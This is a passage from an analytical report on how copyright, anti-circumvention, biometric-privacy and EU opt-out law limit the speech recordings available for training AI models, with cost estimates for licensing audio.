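YouTube's terms are a contract with its users, so a creator generally cannot sue a third party for breaking them. Creators have instead sued under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law that bans bypassing technology that controls access to a copyrighted work. This claim has advantages over an ordinary copyright suit because courts have generally not required creators to register their videos with the US Copyright Office first, and because fair use, the main defence of AI companies, may not excuse bypassing access controls.

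The owners of three YouTube channels, including H3H3 Productions, sued the chip company Nvidia on 26 November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Faces Class Action Over Scraping YouTube to Train AI* (2025), they accused it of scraping millions of videos to train Cosmos, a model that generates video. Their complaint cited internal messages that the news site 404 Media had published. 404 Media had reported that Nvidia was collecting "a human lifetime" of video every day. A lifetime of 80 years is about 700,000 hours, roughly as much video as people upload to YouTube in a day.

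H3H3's parent company, Ted Entertainment, has made essentially the same claim against Apple, Amazon, Meta, ByteDance and OpenAI (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Apple, Amazon seek dismissal of Ted Entertainment’s DMCA anti-circumvention cases*, 2026). These cases are among many US copyright suits against AI companies. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a website that follows the litigation, had 139 on its map at the end of August.

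The suits depend on the difference between an access control and a copy control. An access control, such as the password for a film service, keeps people from reaching a work. A copy control stops people who can watch or listen to a work from saving the file. The DMCA bans selling tools that defeat either kind, but bans using them only against access controls, according to *UMG Records v. Uncharted Labs Inc* (2026), a summary of one of the cases by the law firm Loeb & Loeb.

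YouTube's main protection is a "rolling cipher", a changing code that the video player has to work out before it can fetch the media file. Apple argues that this cannot be an access control because anybody can watch the videos. MacRumors' *Apple Responds to Lawsuit Filed by Three YouTube Channels* (2026) quotes Apple's filing: "No password. No payment. No lock. No key." According to Kim's *Nvidia Says YouTubers' AI Scraping Suit Undermines Fair Use* (2026), Nvidia argues that Congress treated copy controls differently from access controls, leaving people free to bypass copy controls so that they could make fair use of works they already had access to.

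Creators can answer that YouTube lets the public play a stream in its player but gives nobody access to the underlying file. Judges have so far let that theory go forward. An early ruling on 15 April 2026 allowed Sony Music and other record companies to proceed against Udio, a start-up whose model generates songs (Hellerstein, *Order and Opinion Denying Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2026). Udio had argued that YouTube's system controls only copying, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sony Copyright Suit Survives AI Music Generator's Dismissal Bid* (2026).

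Four more defendants then failed to get creators' suits thrown out:

- Snap lost in August, according to MediaPost's *Judge Sides Against Snap In Scraping Battle* (2026).
- ByteDance, TikTok's owner, lost on 2 October. The judge found it plausible that the company had bypassed at least some of YouTube's protections, according to Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*.
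- Apple lost on 9 October, when Judge Richard Seeborg let the suit that Ted Entertainment and two other creators had brought in April go ahead, according to MediaPost's *Apple Must Face Suit Over YouTube Scraping* (2026).
- Runway, which makes video generators, lost in New York around the start of November, according to Law360's *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says*.

At this stage judges assume that the facts in a complaint are true, so none of these rulings establishes that a company bypassed anything. The creators' suits concern models that make video, and the Udio suit concerns songs. But a developer who wants the speech on YouTube has to fetch the same files through the same cipher. If the creators win at trial or on appeal, their argument will apply equally to a developer who keeps only the sound.

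The DMCA allows damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. YouTube videos average about ten minutes, so a million hours is about 6 million videos. If a court counted each download as one act, the damages would be between $1.2 billion and $15 billion.

Web text rarely involves this kind of claim, because most pages have no lock. Many sites publish only a robots.txt file, which lists pages that automated programs are requested not to visit. In December 2025 a federal court dismissed the publisher Ziff Davis's claim that OpenAI had circumvented a protection by ignoring such a file, as summarised in Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026). Other claims in the case survived.

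The legal gap between text and speech comes from how sites protect their pages, and text sites can add protections too. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) covers a dispute over a tool that allegedly imitates human visitors to get past Google's bot defences, so that the AI company Perplexity can extract snippets of Reddit posts from search results. The court treated puzzles and bot detection as access controls even though any person can read the results. If more websites install such defences, the gap will narrow.

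### Fair use in American courts

A developer who obtains recordings without bypassing anything still has to copy them, and the law on that copying is unsettled. US courts excuse some unlicensed copying as fair use, depending largely on its purpose and its effect on the market for the original. *The Open Questions in U.S. Generative AI Copyright Litigation* (Dunning and Bepko, April 2026) still described fair use as the central issue in dozens of suits over AI training.

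In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled for Anthropic and Meta in lawsuits brought by book authors. Vince Chhabria, the judge in Meta's case, decided that those particular authors had shown too little evidence of harm to their market, but warned that training without permission would often be illegal.

On 29 September 2026, a federal appeals court reached the opposite result in a case involving ROSS Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on case summaries from its competitor Westlaw. According to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, 2026), the court distinguished that tool from generative AI, so the larger question is still open.

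All three cases were about written works, but market harm was important in them and may be important for speech too. If so, fair use may protect transcribing recordings for a text model better than training a voice model on the sound. A chatbot that learned some facts from a podcast's transcript doesn't obviously replace the podcast, but a speech generator trained on audiobooks can narrate the next audiobook, and ROSS lost after building a product that competed with its source.

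Courts may also hold a company liable for how it acquired its copies, even if training on them is lawful. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books even though the judge had found the training itself to be fair use. In the Meta case, authors wanted an early appeal on whether downloading pirated copies for training is infringement regardless of how the company later uses them. Williams, in *AI Litigation Tracker*, reports that Judge Chhabria refused, calling the question difficult but expecting a final judgment soon. An appeals court's answer could affect developers who downloaded speech without permission, since their use of the recordings might also be lawful even if the downloading was not.

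### The European opt-out

The European Union has settled more of this by statute. Its 2019 copyright directive allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for text and data mining (automated analysis), unless the rights holder has reserved that use. For works online, the reservation must be machine-readable. Research organisations and cultural institutions that mine works for scientific research can ignore these reservations. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting reservations.

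These rules fit websites better than recordings. A newspaper that runs its own site can put a reservation where a crawler will find it. A podcaster's episode may be on a dozen apps, and a YouTube creator has no control over the site's technical files. It is also unclear whether a ban in ordinary prose, such as the one in YouTube's terms, counts as a reservation. In December 2025 an appeal court in Hamburg found that a plain-language ban on a stock-photo site was not machine-readable by the standards of 2021, when the copying took place. Software has become much better at interpreting ordinary prose since then, so a court could decide differently about recordings copied today.

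The exception covers only copyright and related rights. It gives a developer no permission under data protection law, which treats a recording of an identifiable person as personal data even if it is public.

### Claims from the speakers

In the United States, speakers are testing the laws on voices and biometrics. Journalists, podcasters and audiobook narrators have filed nine lawsuits in federal court in Chicago against Adobe, Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, ElevenLabs, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Samsung. The American Bazaar's *Apple, Meta, and 7 tech giants face lawsuit over AI voice training* (2026) names the Chicago journalist Carol Marin and the Pulitzer Prize winners Yohance Lacour and Alison Flowers among the plaintiffs.

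The plaintiffs in these suits rely mainly on Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, not on copyright law. The act requires a company to tell people before it collects their biometric data, get their consent and publish a schedule for destroying the data. Damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. Since a 2024 amendment, a person can generally recover only once for the same kind of collection, however many times the company repeated it.

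A company's potential liability under this law therefore depends on how many people in Illinois it recorded, and hardly at all on how long they spoke. A thousand hours of short clips from different people would be riskier than a thousand hours of one talk-show host. If a training set contained the voices of 100,000 people with valid claims, the damages would be $100 million to $500 million.

The statute covers a "voiceprint", and a recording of someone talking is not necessarily one. The defendants could argue that a model which learns general patterns of speech never measures any individual's voice. Preparing the data may be harder to defend. Xiaomi's pipeline for MiMo-Audio, for example, labeled who was speaking when, and programs that do this usually calculate a numerical profile of each voice. A court would have to decide whether a temporary profile with no name attached can identify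 a person.

In the defendants' first responses, Apple's lawyers said that the plaintiffs "allege only that their recordings are available on the internet" and offer no facts to suggest that Apple trained on them. Meta called the claim against it incorrect and said it tells people how it uses their data. Google and Meta asked the judges to dismiss the suits in late July 2026, according to MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026). In late August the nine cases were before seven judges, and Apple had asked for a single judge to handle them all.

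David Greene, a former host on the American public radio network NPR, has made a narrower claim, that Google imitated his voice for NotebookLM, a program that can turn documents into a podcast-style conversation between two synthetic hosts. Google says it based the voice on a professional actor it hired. After a federal court sent the case back to the California courts, a state judge rejected Google's attempt to have it thrown out at the start (Coats, *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*, 29 October 2026).

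Greene's suit is about a model's output, so a resemblance that listeners recognise may help to prove the claim. The Illinois plaintiffs have to show that companies trained models on their recordings, which is hard when the companies don't publish their sources. A developer can reduce the risk of a claim like Greene's by preventing its model from imitating particular people, but that would not undo an unlawful collection of voice data.

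### Private recordings

Private recordings face the strictest limits. WhatsApp users' stored voice messages may contain ten or more times as much speech as all the public sources, but they are encrypted and their senders have not published them. Phone calls are little easier to use. California, for example, requires everyone on a confidential call to consent before anyone records it, and consent to recording for customer service does not clearly cover training a model.

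Companies that already hold private speech have faced legal action for keeping it. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle a US government complaint that it had kept children's recordings from its Alexa voice assistant indefinitely and failed to delete them when parents asked. Amazon had used such recordings to improve its speech recognition.

A service could still ask its users for permission. One year of WhatsApp voice messages may come to 10.6 billion hours. If 1 percent of senders agreed, and they sent a typical amount, they would supply about 106 million hours, more than all the world's podcasts. But each message may also mention other people who have not agreed. In Europe, consent would also have to be specific and easy to withdraw, and it is hard to remove one person's data from a trained model.

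### How much speech a cautious developer could use

Epoch AI argued in 2024 that copyright was unlikely to reduce the total volume of training data by much. Even if courts rejected fair use, it reasoned, individual writers would have trouble proving that a company had used their work and often could not afford to sue. Large publishers can afford to sue, but they can also sell licences, as The Atlantic, TIME and Vox Media have done with OpenAI. Epoch AI thought the greater danger was losing the best material, such as books and reputable news.

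Some of that argument about text carries over to speech, since Apple's defence in Chicago relies on the same problem of proof that Epoch AI described. The prediction about quality also looks right so far, because the people suing over their voices are narrators, podcasters and broadcasters, whose recordings tend to be clear and fluent and to contain a lot of talk.

The prediction about volume is less convincing for speech. Web text is spread across millions of sites, so losing any one makes little difference. If courts decide that nobody may bypass YouTube's cipher, outside developers would lose lawful access to most public speech at once, except for what creators choose to share. The 2024 count would fall from 0.9–1.8 billion hours to roughly 240–500 million. Class actions also weaken the assumption that individuals won't sue, because three channel owners can bring a claim on behalf of thousands.

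Open-data projects assume instead that a developer should use only what the owners have released, which can leave little speech. *The Common Pile* draws on 470,000 hours from some 2,000 openly licensed YouTube channels. That is about 0.02 percent of all the hours on YouTube and less than 0.1 percent of the site's speech. At the pace alleged in the Nvidia suit, a company could download those 470,000 hours in 16 hours.

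| Recordings a developer may use | Speech hours | Transcript tokens |
|---|---|---|
| All public recordings, 2024 | 0.9 to 1.8 billion | 10 to 21 trillion |
| The same without YouTube | 240 to 500 million | 2.7 to 5.6 trillion |
| Podcasts, radio and television only | 133 to 166 million | 1.5 to 1.9 trillion |
| Open-licence YouTube channels in *The Common Pile* | 470,000 | 5 billion |

The last row is a lower bound, because the compilers weren't trying to find every open video. They chose channels by hand, partly because many YouTube users put an open licence on material they don't own, so they missed properly licensed videos on channels they didn't check. They also took nothing from podcasts or parliaments. VoxPopuli, a dataset that Meta released in 2021, contains 400,000 hours of speech from the European Parliament, and YODAS has about 500,000 hours from YouTube videos labelled with an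 open licence. If the three collections didn't overlap, they would total about 1.4 million hours, or 15 billion transcript tokens.

A random sample of YouTube videos could give a better estimate of how much openly licensed audio exists, since each video's page shows its licence. If 1 percent of the site's hours had an open licence, for instance, that would be 25 million hours, more than fifty times the amount in *The Common Pile*. Someone would still need to check how many uploaders owned what they licensed.

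Even an open licence leaves some legal questions unsettled. The usual one on YouTube requires anyone who reuses a video to credit its creator, but it is unclear what credit a model's developer must give. The licence covers copyright, so a guest in the video could still have privacy or biometric claims. YouTube's terms also restrict downloading, whichever licence the creator has chosen. A very cautious developer might therefore want further permission before using even the 470,000 hours.

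Google is in the best position under most of these outcomes. If the uploaders' licence covers training, Google could use most of YouTube even if courts bar everyone else from it. The total volume of usable speech may then stay large, as Epoch AI says, but most of it would be available only to Google.

### What licences would cost

Other companies could pay for what they need, and some already do. Bloomberg reported in January 2025 that AI companies were paying creators $1 to $4 a minute for their unpublished video. In 2024, Reuters reported prices of $100 to $300 an hour for longer films and a tenth of a cent per word for text.

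| Reported price | Price per hour | Cost of a million hours |
|---|---|---|
| Unpublished creator video, low | $60 | $60 million |
| Unpublished creator video, high | $240 | $240 million |
| Longer films, low | $100 | $100 million |
| Longer films, high | $300 | $300 million |
| Written text with as many words as an hour of speech | $8.40 | $8.4 million |

These prices are for video, and buyers pay partly for footage that nobody else has. Audio alone should cost less, as should a bulk purchase from a podcast network or broadcaster with a large back catalogue. Few deals for podcasts and broadcast archives have a public price per hour, so the discount is hard to estimate. It would have to be large for audio to compete with text, because at $60 to $240 an hour, each spoken word costs 7 to 29 times as much as a written one.

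A large developer could afford to license a million hours at the creators' rates. This would cost well below the $1.2 billion minimum in damages for downloading the same amount illegally, if a court treated each ten-minute video as a separate violation. But a million hours adds only 11 billion transcript tokens. Licensing 100 million hours, the amount Xiaomi reports for MiMo-Audio, would cost $6 billion to $24 billion, and licensing all 1.2 billion hours in Educating Silicon's count would cost $72 billion to $288 billion. Transcribing those 1.2 billion hours would cost about $24 million, so licensing could cost thousands of times as much as transcription.

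Licences make more sense when the buyer needs a specific kind of speech. A thousand hours of conversation in a language with little written text would cost $60,000 to $240,000 at the same rates, and a local radio station might accept much less. The buyer could also ask the speakers for consent to use their voices, which is far easier with a few hundred people than with the millions who appear on YouTube.
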